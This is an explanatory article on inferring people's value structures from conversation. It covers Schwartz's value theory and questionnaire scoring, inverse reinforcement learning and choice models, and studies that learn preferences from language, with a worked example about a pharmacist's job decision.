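# Learning the structure of human values from conversation

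## What is a person's value structure, and why look for it in conversation?

People reveal some of what matters to them when they talk to friends, colleagues and, increasingly, AI systems. Researchers in several fields have proposed using such conversations to infer which values a person or group holds, which of those values fit together or conflict, and how they change with circumstances and over the years. The proposal draws on psychology, on research into how people use computers, and on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people want. It doesn't belong to a single research programme, and most studies test only one part of it.

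In an invented example, Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, has an offer to run a department in a city four hours away. Her father, who has Parkinson's disease, lives ten minutes from her flat. She tells a friend over dinner, "I'd be good at it, and nobody has ever asked me to run anything. But Dad fell twice last month. You don't leave your father with strangers." The friend asks what she would do if her brother took over the visits. "Then I'd go," Ruth says, "but he won't." A few days later, she asks a chatbot to help her compare the salaries and the cost of moving. She mentions her father only when the chatbot asks whether anything ties her to the city. "My father is ill," she types, "but I've organised my life around other people for ten years, and I'd like to decide this one for myself."

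### Values, preferences, beliefs and norms

Values, such as security or independence, are desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. This standard definition comes from *Basic Human Values* by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem whose theory is the most widely used in the field.

A preference is narrower: it ranks particular options, such as this job over that one. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, draw the line by saying that a value concerns what someone deems important, a belief what someone holds true, and a preference what someone selects over something else. Ruth believes that her brother won't help. If he changed his mind, her preference between the two jobs would flip, and nothing she values would have changed. (Much of machine learning has worked with a different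 stand-in for what people want, the reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is.)

Norms are easy to confuse with values because people state them together. IPBES's *norms*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, defines a norm as a rule about accepted behaviour that supports a society's underlying values. "You don't leave your father with strangers" is a norm, and we can't tell from it which value Ruth holds. She may care about her father's welfare, or she may dread what the relatives will think. Schwartz separates these two motives. Both lead people to help others, but the first is internal, while people with the second help to avoid bad consequences for themselves.

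### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz derives his list of values from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating people, and ensuring the group's survival and welfare. He originally named ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen, partly because the broader categories hid real differences. For example, the ten-value theory counted both concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety as "security", but in data from Italy, Spain and Germany, the first strongly predicted seeing immigration as harmful and the second did not predict it.

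| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |
| | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| (border) | | Humility |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of what would upset others or break rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| | Tradition: respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
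| | Security: safety and stability | Societal; personal |
| (border) | | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Resources; dominance |
| | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| (border) | Hedonism: pleasure | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Action; thought |

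The rows list the values in roughly their order around a circle, so the last belongs next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and a person can usually serve both with one action. Values far apart conflict. For example, seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need help, and chasing novelty tends to undermine custom. Two broad oppositions summarise the pattern: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

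Researchers derive the circle by asking many people to rate many value items, computing how strongly the ratings of each pair of items go together across those people, and drawing a map that places strongly related items close together. Schwartz reports evidence for the circular arrangement in samples from 67 nations. Neighbouring values blend into each other like the colours of the spectrum, so researchers draw the borders between them for convenience. Schwartz and colleagues caution that distances round the circle may be unequal, so two values drawn opposite each other may not be the pair in sharpest conflict. They are also uncertain where concern for nature belongs on the circle.

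### How the questionnaire scores a person

The standard instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. One of the portraits for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The portraits are based on the idea that people can recognise their own values in somebody else even if they have never put those values into abstract words.

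Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the person's average over all the ratings:

centred score for a value = mean of its three ratings − mean of all 57 ratings

Suppose Ruth rates the three benevolence–caring portraits 6, 5 and 6, a mean of 5.67, and her mean over the whole questionnaire is 4.40. Her centred score for caring is the difference, +1.27. Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 for self-direction–action give her +0.27 on that value, and ratings of 2, 3 and 2 for power–dominance give her −2.07. Her nineteen centred scores make up her value profile. Someone else who averages 5.67 on caring but rates nearly every portrait highly, with an overall mean of 5.40, scores only +0.27 on caring. Schwartz subtracts the overall mean because people use rating scales differently, and because behaviour follows from the trade-off between values, so a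 measure should capture each value's relative importance.

Centring, though, discards each person's average rating. The nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so they can't show whether a person cares a lot or a little about the values overall. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this average can be meaningful, because people who rate all the values low may live less by guiding principles than others do.

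### Four things "structure" can mean

A value structure is a person's or group's values together with their priorities, how they relate to each other, and the situations in which each applies. All of these can change. Four senses of "structure" are worth distinguishing because each would let an AI system predict something that a flat list of values ("family, career, independence") would not.

Most people consider most values at least mildly important, so unranked lists of values look much the same from person to person. People differ in how they rank those values. Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 participants in Israel chose how to split money with an unidentified member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. In every other combination, between 35% and 43% did, including among people who rated both values high. A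 system would therefore have predicted these choices poorly from benevolence ratings alone.

Because values are related, a system that knows which ones a choice serves and which it harms can guess at others that nobody has mentioned. Schwartz reports a study of 2,849 Italian voters in which support for the centre-right in 2001 correlated most positively with security (0.20) and most negatively with universalism (−0.28). The other values fell in between, roughly as their places on Schwartz's circle would suggest. These correlations are modest, but they were larger than those for income, education or age. The circle describes a pattern across many people, so it gives only a starting guess about any one of them. Ruth's ambition conflicts with her care for her father because the job is four hours away, and if the same job were across town, she might never notice a conflict.

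**Dependence on situation.** Schwartz (2022) observes that people pursue competing values, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings. A value has to come to mind before it can affect what someone does, and a job offer brings different values to mind than a car accident. A system that knew how Ruth's priorities vary by situation could predict that she would put achievement first in a question about her work and benevolence first in a question about her weekend. A system with only a flat list of her values would have to predict the same answer to both.

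People's values change over time. People tend to give more weight to the values their circumstances let them pursue and less to the ones they can't. Workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to rate self-direction higher and conformity lower. Power and security are exceptions, because people in economic hardship care about them more. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) reviews studies in which values shifted after migration and during police training, and notes that the shifts usually follow the circle, so that when one value rises, its neighbours rise and its opposites fall. Some shifts fade quickly, as one did among Finnish students after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sometimes an expected shift doesn't appear. Schwartz and colleagues found no significant effect on people's values five or six years after the collapse of communism in Central and Eastern Europe.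 A system that modelled how values change could identify which parts of an old profile were probably out of date, and whether those values had risen or fallen.

### Why conversation, and why not

The PVQ captures priorities well, but by design its portraits mention no context, and a single sitting can't show change. Researchers can repeat the questionnaire to measure change. They can also reword the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family, as Schwartz notes, but they have to know in advance which contexts matter.

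Conversation is a good place to look for values because people give reasons in it, and their reasons reveal their values. Steinert points out that people may explain an action by a trait ("I'm impatient") but don't usually justify one that way, whereas they do treat values as reasons. People also talk about choices that bring their values into conflict. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when a choice has opposite implications for two values they cherish. Ruth phones a friend or opens a chatbot at just such a moment. These moments seem to be common. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal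 advice.

Finally, conversation makes values concrete. Two people can both rate loyalty at 6 and mean different things by it. For this reason, the psychologist Gregory Maio, whose work Steinert discusses, holds that abstract values are best understood through how people apply them. Ruth's "Then I'd go" is evidence about what her priorities depend on, and no questionnaire item would have produced it.

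There is still a strong case for surveys. Schwartz (2023) proposed a values scale for the European Social Survey in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, and called it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from specific opinions, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. A person who names free speech as the most important goal for the country is presumably tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Specific opinions also depend on current conditions. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a well-known four-item scale, the number of respondents who counted as materialists changed substantially, and whether it rose or fell depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time. Both difficulties apply to ordinary conversation, which consists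 almost entirely of specific statements made under current conditions.

Surveys have also been tested on large samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, obtained consistent measurements of all 19 from 9,590 Chinese participants. Most respondents finish in four to eight minutes, and each answers three questions about every value. A conversation doesn't guarantee this coverage, because it may not touch on all the values one wants to measure. Ruth says nothing about nature or religion in either exchange, but that doesn't show she is indifferent to them. If people notice their values mainly when those values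 conflict, a value that Ruth holds firmly and has never had to defend may be one of the last to come up.

Schwartz's objection was partly practical. He allowed that researchers could discover basic values from opinions by asking many questions across many areas of life and looking for consistencies, but a survey couldn't include that many questions. Months of chat might easily supply enough material, but it wouldn't cover the same range of topics, because the speaker picks them. A questionnaire is therefore still the better way to measure a person's general priorities. The interesting claim for conversation is that it can also show how a person's values relate to each other, how they apply in particular situations, and how they change.

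### The proposal in four steps

The general proposal runs as follows.

1. **Collect talk.** Gather conversations, with friends or with a chatbot, that touch on what people care about.
2. **Identify values.** Judge, passage by passage, which values the speaker expresses or opposes.
3. **Infer relations and change.** Work out which values take priority, which conflict, where each applies and what has shifted.
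4. **Use the result.** Apply it, for example to adapt a chatbot's advice or to help people reflect on their own choices.

Different groups have worked on different steps. Yun and colleagues collected conversations and identified values in them. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, and a language model then inferred each person's values from the logs. Work on the relations between values includes the moral graph, a network that records which values people judged wiser than others in a given context. Poole and Jahanbakhsh studied how to use a person's values. They adjusted a language model's advice to the two values most relevant to each question and most important to the user, but they took the users' profiles from the PVQ rather than from conversation. For Ruth, their method would use her 57 ratings and not what she told her friend over dinner.

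## How have machines learned what people want from actions and words?

Researchers were building machines that use people's behaviour to infer what they want long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Much of that work is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the machine searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice.

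Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate the idea with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features:

reward of a path = w₁ × (steps on the rug) + w₂ × (dirt left on the rug) + w₃ × (reaches the goal)

The robot has to learn the three weights. If a person walks the long way round the rug, w₁ is probably negative, since a positive weight would have made the path across the rug better. Many sets of weights fit the same walk. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses this limit in detail. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Two of their three algorithms required a full account of what the person would do in every possible situation. The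 third used a limited number of observed paths, which is closer to the data people can collect in practice.

### Allowing for mistakes

People slip, get distracted and settle for less than the best. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour will discard the true weights after one careless step on the rug. Researchers therefore add a choice model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do, including their errors. In the usual one, better options are exponentially more likely:

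P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are close to the best on average, and assuming as little else about them as possible.

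With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons. With β set to 1, a person is equally likely to pick either option when their rewards are equal, and picks the one with the higher reward 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't show whether someone likes both options or dislikes both. Centring questionnaire scores loses similar information.

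The two-option formula made it practical to learn rewards from people who can't demonstrate a task but can tell good attempts from bad ones. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train neural networks as reward functions. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes three processes in their method that run side by side. The machine acts and improves according to its current estimate of the reward, people compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the reward function to fit their answers.

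A single comparison carries little information. If someone prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both paths reach the goal, we can't tell from their answer how much the goal matters. A demonstration is more informative because the person has chosen one path over every other path in the room, including those that miss the goal. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best evidence to ask for early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

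### People who are trying to teach

All of these methods assume that the person goes about their business while a machine watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that this rules out most of what people do when they want someone to learn. A person who just makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot teaches it less well than one who explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is, and the robot might also ask what a button does. They also pointed out that a robot shouldn't learn to want coffee for itself.

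"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats learning what a person wants as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the reward it gives. The robot does well only by finding out what the human wants, which gives it a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach.

One of their examples shows how this changes behaviour. A woman wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then conclude that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one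 of each, she gives up 0.02 and gets 50 of each from the robot, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would infer from that choice that θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. They did best when they modelled the human as somewhat unreliable. A robot that modelled the human as random learned nothing, and one that modelled the human as perfect could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made larger versions of the game solvable and dropped the requirement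 that the human be fully rational.

Conversation is more like this game than like silent observation, because people choose their words for a listener. But the human in the game knows her reward function from the start, and it never changes, whereas Ruth phones her friend partly because she hasn't worked out what she wants.

### Words as one more kind of choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed treating demonstrations, corrections and words as the same kind of evidence. Each is a choice among things the person could have done, so the choice model applies to all of them. To use the model, a researcher has to specify the options the person was choosing from and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour.

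| What the person does | What else they could have done | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Taken any other path | That path |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Pushed it any other way | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | The path so far, then standing still |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | Any path that keeps off the rug |

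The list of alternatives matters most for language. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and a robot that considers the unused instruction can rule out that reading. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the choice model produces it without any extra rule. However, nobody observes the alternatives, and if the researcher guesses wrongly what else a speaker might have said, the robot will infer the wrong reward.

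Once every act has a probability under each candidate reward function, a learner can combine evidence from different acts by multiplying their probabilities. *MAVRL* (2026) develops this approach for neural networks. It learns one reward function from several types of feedback, with a separate choice model for each type.

### A calculation for Ruth

Suppose Ruth turns down the job, and an observer considers just two hypotheses, that she puts family first or that she puts career first. The observer starts at 50% for each. Declining is worth 2 units more to her than accepting if family comes first, and 2 units less if career does. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that she declines under "family first" and 12% under "career first".

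She then says, "I'd love to go, but the timing is wrong." Someone who puts career first is more likely to say this, so the observer gives the remark a probability of 0.6 under "career first" and 0.3 under "family first". (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Family first | Career first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that she declines | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Belief after she declines | 88% | 12% |
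| Chance of the remark, given that she declined | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Belief after the remark | 79% | 21% |

Each update multiplies the current belief in each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. After the remark, for example, "family first" has 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.264 and "career first" has 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, so the belief in "family first" becomes 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.072), or about 79%.

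The remark moves the observer's belief back towards "career first", but only part of the way, because the decision was stronger evidence. How strong the decision is as evidence depends on the assumed gap. With a gap of 1 instead of 2, the belief in "family first" would rise to 73% when she declined and fall to 58% after the remark. If Ruth would say the same thing out of politeness whatever she valued, the remark would be equally probable under both hypotheses and wouldn't change the observer's belief. If she turned the job down because the salary was too low, the observer can't find that out, because that hypothesis isn't on the list.

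The hardest numbers to justify are 0.3 and 0.6. To use this method on real conversations, researchers need a way to estimate how likely people with different preferences are to say a given thing.

### Learning from unrestricted feedback

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied the feedback people give when nobody tells them how to phrase it. They paired 208 people for an online game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each object was worth. An object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, and then the teacher could type whatever they liked.

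The teachers' feedback took three forms. Most rounds (63%) contained praise or criticism, such as "Keep it up excellent". About a third (34%) contained descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6% contained remarks about what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learners improved.

The researchers' program first used an existing sentiment tool to measure how positive or negative each of these messages was. It then worked out which objects the message was about. It took praise to refer to the objects the robot had just collected, "top left" to refer to the objects in that corner, and "yellow" to refer to yellow objects everywhere. Finally, it adjusted its estimates of what each colour and shape was worth to fit the sentiment. A complaint about yellow lowered the estimate for yellow.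 Praise after the robot collected pink squares raised the estimates for pink squares, but left open whether the teacher liked pink things or squares.

The researchers tested this "literal" learner alongside two others. A "pragmatic" version also assumed that a feature mentioned without any sentiment ("pink circles") is good, and that a feature the teacher doesn't mention is probably not worth pursuing. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the messages from the human pairs. Another 148 people then taught the three programs live. The pragmatic learner earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores, which the programs couldn't.

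Much of the gain therefore came from reading meaning into what teachers left out. That worked because the teachers only had to say which shapes were valuable, and they had few features to mention. Reading omissions the same way in ordinary conversation would be a mistake. Ruth never mentions nature to her friend, so a pragmatic learner would steadily lower its estimate of how much she cares about it.

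### Inferring preferences from a request

People talk to machines more often to get something done than to teach them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, designed a game called FlightPref around such requests. They paired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, one as the user and the other as the assistant. The user received preferences as weights between −1 and 1 on eight features of a flight, such as its price and airline. In each round, both players saw three flights, and the user described the one they wanted. The assistant tried to learn enough to book the right flight in later rounds without asking. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games.

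A request such as "the JetBlue flight" is evidence in two ways. It picks out a flight, and the user presumably wants that flight because of its features. If it happens to be expensive, a learner that looks only at the flight might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. But the user said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline was what mattered. Lin and colleagues put the two together in a model of the speaker:

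P(words, given preferences) = α × P(words, as a way to get the best flight now) + (1 − α) × P(words, as a description of the preferences)

A speaker with α = 1 cares only about today's booking, and one with α = 0 cares only about explaining their tastes. The researchers set α to 0.5, then inferred the eight weights message by message, using the same kind of updating as in Ruth's case.

Using the inferred weights, the full model picked the user's best flight 59.1% of the time on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. A version that treated the words only as a description of the user's preferences scored 57.8%, and one that used only the requested flight scored 52.8%. A program that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would have scored 60.2%.

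Adding the requested flight to the description therefore helped only a little on average, but it helped more as users sent more messages. The learner got the most from users' words at the start, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. After that, users repeated themselves, while each new flight they asked for gave some evidence about all eight features. Ruth's messages would quickly show that her father matters to her, and her later choices would show how much inconvenience she accepts for his sake.

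Some users described lasting preferences, such as which airlines they would never fly with, while others said just enough to identify one flight. A version given the right kind of evidence to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%, but the words alone often don't show which kind that is. For example, "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could express a preference for JetBlue or just be the easiest way to identify a good option.

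These results probably overstate how well the method works. The evaluation used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The researchers had also given users their preferences as explicit numbers, as Sumers and colleagues did with the teachers in their game. Assigning preferences lets researchers check the answer, but people rarely know their own preferences so precisely.

### Asking instead of listening

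If a remark is ambiguous, a system can ask about it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up specific cases for the participant to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted.

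Interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on every topic, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

The participants' paragraphs were also not always a reliable guide to their judgments. On the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information at all, though this may have been chance. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People state general rules without thinking of the exceptions, which a specific case can bring to mind. Ruth's friend raised such a case when she asked what Ruth would do if her brother took over the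 visits.

Questions can also bring up topics that the speaker never would. But the interviewer then decides what the conversation is about, and could influence the answers. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found none. This is reassuring for five-minute interviews about email addresses and bread, but it is weak evidence about months of questions on personal decisions, where people may be less sure of their answers to begin with.

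When a system listens instead of asking questions, people raise what is on their minds, in their own terms and without extra effort. But they may never say the one thing that would distinguish between two hypotheses about what they want. A system could easily combine the two approaches by listening most of the time and asking only when the answer would change its estimate.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

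Sumers and colleagues used hand-made lists to match words to features, and Lin and colleagues trained a language model on flight requests. More recent systems can use general-purpose language models to interpret what people say. The open question is now how to draw sound inferences from those interpretations.

Robotics researchers have mostly used words and demonstrations for different purposes. In *Masked IRL* (2025), the robot learns which features matter from an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop", and learns how to act on them from demonstrations. In tests in simulation and on a robot arm, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses spoken corrections to add missing features and demonstrations to set their weights. The same pattern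 appeared in FlightPref, where words identified a few important features and choices gradually filled in the rest.

Other work applies the inference to dialogue. *Where and What* (2026) describes a system for recommending products in conversation. A language model converts each thing the shopper says into a short structured record, such as a request to compare two items. The system treats each record as an action towards a hidden goal and infers the goal from the sequence of actions. It also allows for changes in the shopper's preferences between turns, which the earlier games did not.

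A simpler method is to give a language model the conversation and ask what the person prefers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on feedback in chat logs, prompts a model to list up to five points on how a user likes the assistant to respond, based on the user's past messages. The resulting list covers the style of the answers more than what the user cares about in life.

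Language models may not weigh such evidence well without special training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a flight task with five rounds. The models saw which of three flights a simulated user chose each time, with no conversation, and had to recommend the next one. The researchers compared each recommendation with that of a program that calculated the probabilities exactly. An untrained model agreed with the program at close to chance. A model trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time. One trained on the program's own recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, agreed 84% of the time, though the measure favours this model. The main experiments also used Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, so larger current models may do better without training.

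Inverse reinforcement learning applied to chat logs can produce a result about the chatbot rather than the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies it to conversations with AI companions, treating the chatbot as the actor and the user's messages as the circumstances it responds to. The reward function it recovers therefore describes which responses the chatbot favours when a user is vulnerable. To learn what the user wants, researchers would have to model the user's messages as choices.

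### Preferences that stay in one task

Nearly all of these methods learn what someone prefers within a single task. Lin and colleagues tested their weights on new flights, and Li and colleagues tested their interviews about stealing bread on further cases of stealing bread. This is enough for many purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine could perform nearly as well as the expert it learned from, judged by the expert's true reward function, even if it never recovered that function.

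The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose the only rug in the room is red. A robot that has learned to avoid red things will behave just like one that has learned to avoid rugs, until someone moves it to a room with a blue rug. Similarly, two people with identical weights in FlightPref might prefer cheap flights for different reasons. One is saving to pay for her father's care, and the other dislikes waste. The weights predict the same bookings for both, but they don't predict which person would accept a better-paid job with longer hours.

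A value should carry over in this way, since it holds across situations by definition. But a reward function contains only the features its designers put in, usually properties of the options, such as price or number of stops. The calculation about Ruth included values only because someone had written "family first" and "career first" into it, along with the assumption that each was worth 2 units in a decision about this job. If her hospital now asks her to work nights, an observer who is 79% confident in "family first" still can't predict her choice without knowing whether night shifts would keep her from her father or free her to visit him during the day.

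## What must be true for talk to reveal values?

Anyone who concludes from Ruth's dinner with her friend that she puts her father first is relying on assumptions that the conversation doesn't establish. Written out as an argument, the inference has six premises:

1. Speakers are sincere enough that they mostly mean what they say.
2. The observer can separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the speaker's values.
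3. The talk covers the values in question.
4. The observer decodes the words correctly.
5. The speakers represent the people the observer wants to learn about.
6. The choice model is roughly right, so the observer knows how people with different values would talk.

If all six premises hold, the inferred values should be close to people's actual values. More conversation helps satisfy some of them. A year of Ruth's chats would cover more topics than one dinner and show how she talks to different listeners. But it wouldn't correct a wrong choice model, because the observer would misread each new conversation in the same way.

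### Sincerity and audience

People joke, flatter each other and ask chatbots to write speeches for villains. Much of this insincere talk is easy to spot and leave out, but it's harder to interpret people who mean what they say and act otherwise. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's ratings of the ten values with how often they did things that express those values. Ratings and behavior were strongly related for stimulation and tradition, moderately for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weakly for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

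Stated values and behavior can match weakly even when people are honest about their values. Most people will help a colleague who asks, however they rank benevolence, because refusing would be rude. This limits what an observer can infer about behavior from sincere talk. Someone who speaks warmly about kindness may behave much like everyone else, at least in everyday situations where social expectations are strong.

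People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. It's usually hard to measure because researchers don't know the true answers. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau avoided this problem by asking recent graduates about their academic record and checking the answers against the university's files. Graduates who answered on the web admitted more unflattering facts, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

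People might be franker with a machine than with a person. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer. Participants who believed a computer was running the interviewer said they were less afraid to disclose things and tried less to manage the impression they made than those who believed a person was controlling it. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

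Both studies concern embarrassing facts and feelings, and people may not treat their values the same way. The second also suggests that what people disclose depends on whom they believe they are talking to, so a chatbot user who thinks the company's staff might read the conversation may still hold back. People can also want a chatbot's approval, or phrase a request so that it will comply.

The audience can greatly affect how much a remark reveals about the speaker's values. Suppose someone who puts family first would make Ruth's remark, "You don't leave your father with strangers", with probability 0.6, and someone who puts career first would make it with probability 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). An observer who starts at 50% for each moves to 86% for "family first". Now suppose Ruth's friend is known to judge people who neglect their parents. Someone who puts career first might then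 make the remark with probability 0.5, and the observer should move only to 55%. The words are the same in both cases, so the observer has to learn about the friend from somewhere else.

It helps to hear the same person talk to several listeners. If Ruth says much the same to her friend, her manager and a chatbot, it's less likely that she says it because of who is listening. But if she says different things, the observer still can't tell whether she is adjusting her words to the listener or whether different things matter to her in different relationships.

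### What the talk covers

An observer needs each value to come up at least once and must not mistake silence for indifference. To learn which of two values takes priority, the observer also needs a case in which they conflict. Ten values make 45 pairs, and nineteen make 171. Ruth's dinner provides good evidence about one or two of these pairs, and even years of conversation would probably leave many of them out. For those, Schwartz's circle could supply only starting guesses.

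Options that people rarely consider pose a related difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like. The observer generally can't recover all of the learner's preferences by assuming only that the learner's choices become nearly as good as the best available. The learner must also give some sign of how they rank the options they don't favour. A stronger choice model, such as the exponential one from the previous section, can give the observer guarantees, but these depend on how often the learner visits each situation.

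This result matters especially for Ruth, because she is partly working out what she wants as she talks. The paper also points out that a learner's choices can't match the exponential choice model perfectly, since the learner would have to know exactly how much each option was worth to them. An observer who applies that model to someone who is still deciding will mistake some of that person's uncertainty for preference.

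### Reading the words, and whose words they are

Decoding errors matter most when they all go in the same direction. More conversation will mostly average out the damage if a reader misses one joke in ten at random, but if the reader mistakes a polite regional way of declining for real reluctance, it will only make the mistake look better supported. How accurately people and language models label values in text has to be measured, and checking their labels against the speaker's own account can expose both kinds of error.

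The premise about representation depends on whose values the observer wants to learn. If the aim is to learn Ruth's values, she is the right speaker, but the moments when she opens a chatbot may not represent her life. If the aim is to learn the values of a city or a country, the speakers have to resemble its people, and they may not, because people choose whether to talk to chatbots.

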